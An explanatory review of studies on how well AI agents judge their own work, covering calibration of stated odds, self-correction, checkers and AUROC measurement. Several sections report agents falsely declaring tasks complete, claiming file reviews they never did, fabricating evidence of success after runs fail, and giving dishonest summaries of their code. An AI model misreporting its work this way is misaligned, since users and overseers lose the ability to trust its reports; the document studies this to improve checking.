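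Training can improve this skill. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the human labels, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger models they compared it with. When Scout chose among several finished attempts at each terminal task, 90.2% of its choices were successful, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On software repairs, the rates were closer, at 78.0% for Scout and 75.8% for Gemini.

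### Self-correction and outside feedback

A judge reading another agent's run has one advantage over that agent because it didn't make the decisions it has to question. Research on single answers had already raised doubts about self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, presented in 2024, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 generally didn't improve their answers to reasoning problems by reviewing them without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

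Later models are far better at reasoning, but the evidence on how well they monitor themselves is mixed. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which prompts to reflect improved performance on reasoning tasks, but it also describes reasoning models that reinforced their own errors through faulty reflection. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which attempting a task several times didn't reliably help, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempt had worked.

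Unlike the models in the 2024 study, agents can get outside feedback by running a test or looking at the result of an action, but they have to choose an informative check. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from a written description of what a customer wanted. For tasks that started from an empty folder, the coding agent could try its work on two example cases. The researchers then tested the finished agent on six hidden cases, which covered requirements in the description that the examples left out.

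Products that had scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The agents had fitted their products to the two examples. Giving the agents more examples or explicitly telling them to test changed the scores somewhat, but results on the hidden cases stayed low.

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) found a similar problem in long programming projects. Each project had 5 to 15 requests, each involving several hours of work on code the agent had already written. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every request in only 18.5% of its runs. Agents that failed had often checked their work only against their own expectations. In most projects, they could not see the tests that decided the result.

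### False claims of completion

When an agent declares its task finished, it is making a simple forecast of success, which is often wrong. In the programming projects that Zeng and colleagues set, the agents that failed had often stopped early and reported success.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports on web tasks that the researchers had deliberately made harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99% to 100% of their runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. These declarations carry almost no information about success, because the agents make them whatever the result. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were more selective, declaring completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had still failed.

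In one of these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The researchers had set up the site to send back a false success message. The agent accepted the message and declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status.

Agents sometimes claim work they never did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which agents had to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in runs with such claims. The agent could have found the gap without judging the quality of its work, by comparing the list of required files with the files it had opened.

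Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, so it was usually a response to a run that had already gone wrong. A confident report late in a failing run is therefore especially suspect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even an agent that completes its task can misdescribe what it did or observed.

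### When the checker shares the mistake

Checking work is easier than doing it when a quick test can reveal a wrong result without repeating the work. An agent may need an hour to find the bug that crashes a calendar program on 29 February, but it can test a fix in seconds by setting the date and seeing whether the program still crashes. Some results have no such test. To confirm that a literature search missed nothing important, a checker has to search again.

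Even a quick test is of little use if it rests on the same misunderstanding as the work. Suppose the user wants the calendar to show 29 February birthdays on 1 March in non-leap years, and the agent misreads this as 28 February. It writes the code and then the test for 28 February. The test can catch a slip in the code, but it passes here because it expects the same wrong date.

A passing check is also weaker evidence of success when the checker can share the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent's work is right 60% of the time, and a check passes all of the correct work and 20% of the faulty work. A pass raises the chance that the work is right from 60% to 88%. Now suppose that in half of the faulty cases the checker shares the agent's misunderstanding and always passes the work. It then passes 60% of all faulty work, and a pass raises the chance to only 71%.

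Zhao and colleagues tested how much a checker gains from seeing the requirements. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether it had already passed the point of no return. With only the name of the task, the model caught 18.2% of the runs that had. With the main requirements as well, it caught 28.8%. The gain depended on the cause of the failure:

| Cause of the failure | Caught with task name only | Caught with requirements |
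|---|---|---|
| Agent ignored a stated requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Agent acted on a false assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Agent lacked knowledge or ability | 12% | 30% |
| Something in the environment blocked the agent | 38% | 42% |

When an agent is blocked, error messages and repeated attempts usually reveal the problem, so giving the model the requirements adds little. But an agent that has overlooked a requirement can work smoothly while doing the wrong task. Even with the requirements, the model caught fewer than a third of the runs that went on to fail, and it almost never flagged one while it could still be saved.

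These results suggest giving the checker the original request and the raw results of the agent's actions, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. In the study of 95 failed runs, the annotator estimated that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors. Nobody reran the tasks with such a checker, so we don't know how many errors it would actually have caught or how many runs it would have saved.

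A new copy of the same model, started without the agent's history, would be less likely to defend the agent's earlier reasoning, but it would have the same gaps in knowledge. Zhao and colleagues attribute 24% of decisive errors to missing knowledge of a subject or tool, and a second copy could easily approve those errors because it lacks the same knowledge. A test that runs the program doesn't depend on either copy's knowledge, as long as someone who understands the task has chosen what to test.

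## Agents' stated odds before, during and after coding tasks

An agent that reports success after almost every run could still give its user useful information by attaching a probability to each report. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues measured how good such probabilities are on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software tasks that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100 tasks, in runs of up to about 15 minutes.

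The estimates came from a separate agent using the same model, which could read files and search the code's history but couldn't change or run anything. It saw the task description and the original code before the run, the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and the finished patch afterwards.

| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
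| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

All three models' average estimates of success were at least 34 percentage points too high, both before and after the run. Gemini's average estimate before the run was 99%, so its estimates could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful runs were below 30%.

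The estimates made after the run were less accurate than a constant forecast that gave every task the model's actual success rate. The constant forecast would get Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the estimates scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. None of the methods tested before or after the run beat the constant forecast.

Opus 4.5's stated confidence is better calibrated on short questions than in its reviews of finished patches. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.149 on the short questions. The model answered 74.5% of them correctly, and its stated confidence added information, since a constant forecast of 74.5% would have scored a worse 0.19. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.14, compared with 0.37 for the patch reviews.

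### Ranking tasks before and after the work

Agents' estimates before the run ranked successes above failures slightly better than their estimates after it, although the agents had less information then. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. All three models showed this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Claude's 95% confidence intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before the run and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, and Gemini had only 22 successful runs.

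Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the run, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, that the working agent might not know the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine. After seeing the patch, it gave 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

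The reviewers also couldn't run the code, which would have given them the most useful evidence about a finished patch. They had to judge by reading whether it would pass tests they hadn't seen. The result is therefore weak evidence about reviewers that can test a patch.

The models' overconfidence doesn't seem to come from a preference for their own work. On 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. All four averages were far too high. Kaddour and colleagues interpret GPT's ratings as self-preference, but the simplest reading of both models' ratings is that GPT's patches were better or looked better. GPT also succeeded more often on the full set of tasks.

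### Doubt that grew in good and bad runs

Confidence fell between the first and last checkpoints in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout, so the drop was little help in identifying runs that were going wrong.

Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so stopping the runs with the steepest falls would have stopped a slightly larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones. The correlation was only −0.20, and the other two models showed no significant relation between the size of the drop and the outcome.

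Gemini is a possible exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the halfway point and stayed there, and its halfway estimates ranked runs better than those it made before or after the task. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and GPT's stayed close to chance.

Claude's average estimate of its chance of success on the same 100 tasks fell from 64% to 17%, then rose to 61%, while the actual success rate was 27%. Sound forecasts wouldn't drift like this on average. At the halfway point the estimate was only ten points too high, but this was because it happened to be near the actual rate as it fell.

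### What the bug-finding prompt adds

In the standard review, the reviewer gives the probability that the patch is correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried instructing the reviewer to find problems. It had to explore the surrounding code, look for flaws such as unhandled edge cases, and report them before giving a probability.

One failed patch for the book catalogue Open Library was supposed to make an identifier appear in search results by adding it to a list of fields to fetch. The standard reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success, noting that the added line matched similar entries. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

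Prompting the reviewer to find bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. The share of failed runs that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The prompt may have made the reviewer lower every estimate, which improves calibration when estimates are too high but doesn't help tell good patches from bad ones. Or it may have exposed real flaws, in which case confidence should fall more for failed patches than for successful ones.

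| Model | ECE, standard and bug-finding | AUROC, standard and bug-finding | Drop for successful patches | Drop for failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.51, 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.24 | 0.55, 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt only lowered the estimates overall, which recalibration does better and with less computation. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which uses runs with known results to fit a curve that converts each stated probability into an observed success rate. It reduced the ECE of GPT's standard reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. This low ECE is less useful than it sounds, because GPT's estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. A well-fitted curve would place most of them near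 35%, much like the constant forecaster, which is perfectly calibrated but can't rank runs.

Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more for failed patches than for successful ones, so the search for bugs may have turned up real information. The evidence is suggestive at best (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Searching for bugs also took about twice as many steps (23.4 instead of 12.7) and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

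The team also reports that the models' shared predictions were right more often with bug-finding, though this result is harder to interpret. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the run on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With bug-finding, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. The models had been predicting success for almost everything, and most attempts failed, so any change that made them predict failure more often would have raised the share of correct agreements, even if it added no information about individual tasks.

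Taking the lower of the estimates from before and after the run reduced ECE to 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that the more cautious estimate is usually right, but the lower estimate would usually be closer to the truth whenever most runs fail and most estimates are too high. Taking the higher estimate ranked the runs best, with an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, but made overconfidence worse.

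### Estimates in advance on short programs

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) collected estimates on a much larger set of easier tasks, the 1,140 short Python problems in BigCodeBench, each of which a model can answer in one reply. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families stated their chance of solving each problem, and separately tried to solve it. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise use it to solve the problem before estimating its chances.

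Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". Most could still tell harder problems from easier ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank problems better. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, so better self-assessment probably doesn't come automatically with greater ability.

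### The work-contract experiment

To study forecasts that affect decisions, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each to solve one BigCodeBench problem. A model could decline a contract or accept it, and if it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. All its earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in its context.

The researchers built the series from problems that all the original models had solved and problems that all of them had failed, in equal numbers overall. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, as would one that declined every contract. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. Each model went through 512 series.

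Experience helped some models much more than others. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned more with experience. Claude Opus 4, a more capable model than the earlier Sonnets, did worse than all of them. Even after eight contracts, every model's average stated chance of success was above the true rate of 50%.

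Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more without getting better at ranking the problems. To see how this is possible, suppose that 50 of 100 contracts are feasible, and that a model gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. A model that accepts all 100 earns nothing. If it becomes more selective and accepts 40 feasible contracts and 20 impossible ones, it earns $20. It may have been able to rank the contracts this well from the start, but that ability could not affect its earnings while it accepted every contract. Declining contracts at random would not have helped, since on average half of those it accepted would still fail.

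Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models' choices made sense given their own estimates. They sorted each model's decisions by how much money it had made so far and looked for a cut-off in its estimates above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. For every model, a cut-off accounted for almost all the decisions. The researchers conclude that the models were roughly rational but made poor decisions because their estimates were overoptimistic.

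They then derived how much each model valued money. At the cut-off $p$, a rational agent with wealth $w$ and utility $u$ is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$p\,[u(w+1)-u(w)] = (1-p)\,[u(w)-u(w-1)]$$

An agent that maximizes only expected profit has a cut-off of 50%. For an agent with a cut-off of 80%, losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse.

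Utility always rose with wealth in this analysis because the equation guarantees it for any cut-off between 0 and 100%, where both brackets must have the same sign. The researchers count this result as a sign of rationality, but the check could not have failed. The cut-off itself is better evidence, although the models wrote each estimate and decision in the same short reply, and a model that had just written "90%" would rarely follow it with a refusal.

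The apparent risk aversion could also be a correction for overconfidence. If a model states 80% when its true chance of success is 50%, it maximises its expected profit by accepting only contracts it rates at 80% or higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have learned from its failures to discount its stated odds when making decisions, without changing the odds themselves much. The analysis can't distinguish this from a dislike of losses because it treats the stated odds as the model's beliefs. The instructions also encouraged caution by telling models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as signs of overconfidence.

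The experiment suggests that better estimates would lead to better decisions about what to attempt. A user who lets an agent choose its own work could also use the agent's past record to set the cut-off for attempting a task, without requiring the agent to correct its estimates.

### Estimates after every tool call

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tracked agents' confidence throughout runs on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which involve repairing existing software. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, it estimated its chance of resolving the issue with the calls it had left, and it gave a final estimate after submitting. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two.

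All the models were overconfident from start to finish. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially.

The Sonnet models' ability to rank successful runs above failing ones improved over the early steps and then dropped below its starting level. Their confidence in failing runs rose more slowly than their confidence in successful ones, but eventually caught up. In the OpenAI models, except GPT-5.1 with reasoning, this ranking ability improved as the runs went on.

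Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked runs significantly better with their final estimate, made after submission, than with their first. Several Sonnet models regained much of their lost ability to tell successful runs from failed ones when the prompt asked them to judge the submitted work. Perhaps they then considered the result afresh instead of adding to the confidence they had built up during the run.

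Models with reasoning were no better than those without it at calibration or at noticing when a run was off course, and some did worse, although the researchers had expected reasoning to help with both. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports later tests in which agents predicted their own scores on long, specialised tasks. Reasoning again made virtually no difference. The agents were overconfident on average, and the smallest model was the most overconfident.

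### Why confidence fell in one study and rose in the other

Claude's confidence fell steeply during runs in the February 2026 study and rose during runs in the December 2025 one. The two teams measured different things under the same name:

| | Kaddour and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the estimate | A separate agent that reads the run so far | The working agent |
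| Timing | 25%, 50% and 75% of each run | Every tool call |
| Question | Chance of success, with prompts to consider whether the approach is sound and whether there are signs of confusion | Chance of resolving the issue with the remaining tool calls |
| Runs that have finished | Not part of the mid-run averages | Keep their last estimate in the averages |
| Claude models | Opus 4.5 | Mostly Sonnet models, up to 4.5 |

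The question each agent was asked probably explains much of the difference. An agent told to look for confusion in half-finished work will usually find something wrong, since unfinished code tends to be broken. Opus 4.5's estimate rose from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% for the completed patch, which supports this explanation because the low estimate seems to have been partly a judgment of the unfinished work and only partly a forecast of the result. Barkan and colleagues told the agent at the start that its budget was more than it strictly needed, and reminded it after every call how many calls it had left.

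Estimates may also depend on whether they come from the working agent or from a separate agent that has made no earlier estimates. The working agent has already chosen its approach and has its earlier estimates in its context, so its new estimates may stay close to the earlier ones.

The rise for Claude Sonnet may also be partly due to how the averages treat finished runs. When an agent submitted its work after 20 calls, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to call 70. If agents are most confident just before they submit, the average will rise as more runs finish, even if confidence in the unfinished runs stays flat. The checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% avoid this because every run is still in progress at those points.

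Neither team asked both questions on the same runs, so the size of each effect is unknown. Differences between the models and the benchmarks could also contribute.

The studies agree more about how well models ranked runs by likelihood of success. In both studies, Claude models ranked runs less accurately late in the run than earlier. GPT-5.2-Codex stayed near chance throughout, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning was the only OpenAI model whose ranking didn't improve from step to step. Confidence usually moved in the same direction in successful and failed runs.

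The findings differ on whether judging finished work helps. Reflection after submission helped several Sonnet models, but the separate reviewers did no better than they had with their estimates before the run. The working agents had seen the results of any tests they ran, while the reviewers had only the patch and the code. An estimate that can draw on test results is closer to what a user would get from a coding agent.

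### Models released since spring 2026

Tests of newer models are smaller or less direct, but they give little sign that overconfidence has gone away. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used ProgramBench, where an agent must recreate a program from its documentation and an executable copy, without the source code. Hidden tests score each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agents estimated their own scores at the end of the run.

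Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points. Their estimates correlated weakly with the actual scores and were high even for failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave its estimate in a separate exchange after the run, also consistently overestimated its scores, with estimates in the mid-90s for several attempts that scored below 50.

Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually underestimated its score in the same separate exchange, typically by more than ten points. It gave itself 86 for two attempts that scored 99.5 and 96.7. A commenter on *your agents are not time aware*, an earlier version of the work posted on the forum LessWrong, suggested that a model may take a separate question about how well it did as a hint that something is wrong with its work. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol got the same question and was still overconfident.

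Opus 5 may instead underrate itself because its self-ratings stayed close to Opus 4.8's while its work improved. Its average score was 96.8, compared with 65.1 for Opus 4.8, which often rated itself at around 80. A model that always rates itself in the 80s will look overconfident when its work scores 65 and underconfident when it scores 97. The results of one very hard task, reimplementing the PHP programming language, fit this explanation. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both rated themselves at about 70 but scored 7 and 14.5.

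King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*. They gave another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 and asked it for the probability of success. This isn't self-assessment, but it tests the same skill on recent work. The runs came from the harder part of SWE-bench Verified and from two benchmarks of business workflows and specialised skills.

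| Benchmark | Runs that succeeded | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 39% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| SkillsBench | 49% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The model's ECE is much lower on SWE-bench Verified than on the other two benchmarks, mostly because more of the runs succeeded. If its estimates were too high across the whole range, the ECE equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, which puts its average confidence at about 93%, 97% and 95%, almost the same on all three benchmarks. Qwen-3.8 27B, a much smaller open model, was also badly overconfident but ranked the runs better, with AUROCs of 0.66, 0.60 and 0.65.

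GPT-5.6 Sol also states high confidence outside programming. In a test of question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that it gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% to 100%. When the evidence was in plain view, answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence covered a wider range. In web research, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that average confidence was 77% halfway through runs, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

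The most recent model with comparable results is GPT-6 Sol, though it gave verdicts rather than probabilities. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports how often judges accepted failed patches from 35 agents on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the typical agent's failed patches, compared with about 66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Its rate ranged from 2% to 69% depending on the agent, and all three judges tended to accept more failed patches from more capable agents. A judge that works well on current agents may therefore miss more failures from future ones.

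Anthropic has reported progress on a related problem, models' false claims about their work. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that the earlier Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system card for the 5.1 models lists tests of honesty and factual hallucination, but no test of the odds the model states on coding tasks.

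How often agents falsely claim success depends heavily on the setting. Advani (2026) found in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that agents in simulated customer service falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures when only the agent could act on the system, but in 3% when the customer could act too.

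## When in a run confidence starts to predict the outcome

The most detailed measurements of when an agent's confidence becomes informative come from web research, where an agent may search for dozens of steps before answering. *Last Step Matters* (Zongyue Li et al., August 2026) tested five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The tasks were 200 questions from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online; 289 from its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and 157 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

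Each model attempted every question eight times. It could make up to 80 tool calls to search the web and read pages, and it stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with every call. Li and colleagues also recorded four signals based on token probabilities. To compare runs of different lengths, they took readings at every 10% of a run's length, using only runs of at least 11 steps.

### A signal that arrives at the last step

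Stated confidence at the last step separated successful runs from failed ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 model-benchmark combinations. Halfway through, none of the five signals averaged more than 0.60, and at 90% of the run all of them were still below 0.70. Kimi K2.6's confidence was somewhat more predictive than the other models' early on, but it also became much more predictive at the end.

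| Model | AUROC at 20% | At 50% | At 70% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Combining the early readings hardly helped. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway average from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that used all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. Of the runs with a halfway confidence below 80, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the last step, 95% of the runs with confidence below 80 failed, but they accounted for only 46% of all failures.

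In response to the main prompt, the agent estimated how likely the current step was to retrieve relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. A search can easily be useful in a run that later fails, so the gap between the average confidence of 77% halfway through and the 31% success rate doesn't measure overconfidence about the outcome.

The prompt's wording may also have weakened the early ranking, so the researchers tried two prompts that did ask about the final answer. With Qwen3.5-122B on the two BrowseComp sets, confidence again became informative only near the end. But both prompts asked for the chance that the agent's *current path* would lead to the right answer. An agent can rightly give that path a low chance, abandon it and still succeed.

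### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the late signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of work for another. In one example, the agent's early confidence scores applied to searches it later dropped. The agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, with a confidence of 70 and then 65. It switched to headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize (60), then combined the two clues (55). That search led to a page about Francis L. Bartels, and the agent's confidence rose to 85, 90 and 95 as it confirmed the answer.

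The researchers counted switches by searching the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In 200 hand-labelled runs, this method almost never flagged a switch where there was none, but it missed about a quarter of the real ones. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of HLE runs. The average BrowseComp run had 8.5 switches.

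Confidence predicted correct answers better after the last detected switch. In the five steps before it, the correlation between confidence and a correct answer stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. By the final step, confidence in correct runs was 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run, while in incorrect runs it was 6 points below.

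This pattern doesn't show that switching delays the signal. Nobody can tell which switch is the last until the run is over, and the steps after it tend to be close to the end, when the agent has gathered the most evidence. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar late rise in AUROC for written reasoning and describes it as expected, because later text contains more of the information needed to recover the answer. In the headmaster example, the last switch came one step before the agent opened the right page, so either event could explain the jump in confidence.

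A comparison of benchmarks also counts against switching as the main cause. On HLE, confidence predicted success poorly until late in the run, though only 37% of runs had a detected switch. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, 50% of runs had a detected switch, but the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues count TerminalBench as support for their explanation, but they compare its switching rate only with BrowseComp's. Feedback may matter more, because commands produce output and error messages throughout a run, whereas a search may reveal little until it finds the right page.

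The first half of a research run also contains information that the agent's confidence doesn't reflect. Another model, GLM-5.1, read the first half of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and looked for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. It predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence at that point, so switching can't have made the outcomes wholly unpredictable at halfway. But GLM-5.1 may simply have recognised which questions were hard, and the AUROC doesn't show whether it did. At the end of the run, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.81 for GLM-5.1.

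### How a pooled AUROC can mislead

An AUROC computed over many tasks together is called a pooled AUROC. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each. It succeeds at one 80% of the time and at the other 20% of the time, and it always states exactly those chances. The 20 runs include ten successes and ten failures, which form 100 pairs:

- In 64 pairs, the success is on the easier task and the failure on the harder one, so the forecasts rank them correctly.
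- In 4 pairs, the success is on the harder task and the forecasts rank them wrongly.
- In 32 pairs, both runs are of the same task and have the same forecast, so each pair counts as half.

The pooled AUROC is (64 + 16)/100, or 0.80. The within-task AUROC, which compares successes only with failures of the same task, is 0.5. The agent's forecasts are perfectly calibrated and would help someone choose which task to assign, but they contain no information about which attempts at a given task will fail.

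Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general relation. If $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both runs are of the same task, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{same task}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{different tasks}}$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.32, but $\lambda$ shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. With BrowseComp's 200 questions and eight runs of each, at most one pair in 200 compares two runs of the same question. If an agent attempts each task only once, $\lambda$ is zero, so the pooled AUROC contains no same-task comparisons.

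On real coding tasks, difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored about 80,000 runs of the coding program SWE-agent using only how often the same model had failed the same task in its other runs. The pooled AUROC was 0.945, even though the score used no information from the run being scored. More than 99.93% of the pairs of runs in their data involved different tasks or different models.

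Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found the same with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on SWE-bench Verified. Ranking runs by how many other models had failed the task gave an AUROC of 0.92. Classifiers given the first 20 steps of each run reached only about 0.62, and adding them to a forecast based on task difficulty and the model's general ability did not measurably improve it.

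Both teams tested outside classifiers rather than the agents' stated confidence, but the problem also affects a model's own signals. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that one measure of token-level certainty in reasoning had an AUROC of 0.80 for pairs of answers to different questions and 0.58 for pairs of answers to the same question. The pooled AUROC was also 0.80 because about 99% of the pairs involved different questions.

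### Four comparisons and a step counter

A step's confidence can be higher in a successful run for three reasons. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the step may come at a point in the run where successful runs are more common. Hathidara separated these reasons in October 2026 by computing the AUROC over four sets of pairs:

| Comparison | What it compares | What can raise the score |
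|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Task difficulty, quality of the attempt, position in the run |
| Between-task | The same steps, after replacing each confidence with the average for its task | Task difficulty |
| Within-task | Steps from successful and failed runs of the same task | Quality of the attempt, position in the run |
| Depth-matched within-task | Steps with the same step number in runs of the same task | Quality of the attempt |

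Hathidara also computed each AUROC for a baseline that ignores the agent and ranks earlier steps above later ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, before any training in self-assessment, on 128 household chores from ALFWorld.

| Comparison | Stated confidence | Step number |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Within-task, all steps | 0.65 | 0.75 |
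| Depth-matched, all steps | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The step number predicts the outcome well because failed runs last longer. A run that succeeds after 15 steps has no step 40, so nearly all examples of step 40 come from runs that fail. This baseline drops to chance in the first three steps, when almost every run is still going.

Confidence predicted the outcome better than the step number in those early steps mainly because it distinguished between tasks. Its AUROC was 0.83 between tasks and 0.61 within them (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.70). The depth-matched figure of 0.63 (interval 0.57 to 0.72) is better evidence that confidence reflected something about the particular attempt, but it combines all steps, so it doesn't show when in a run this was true.

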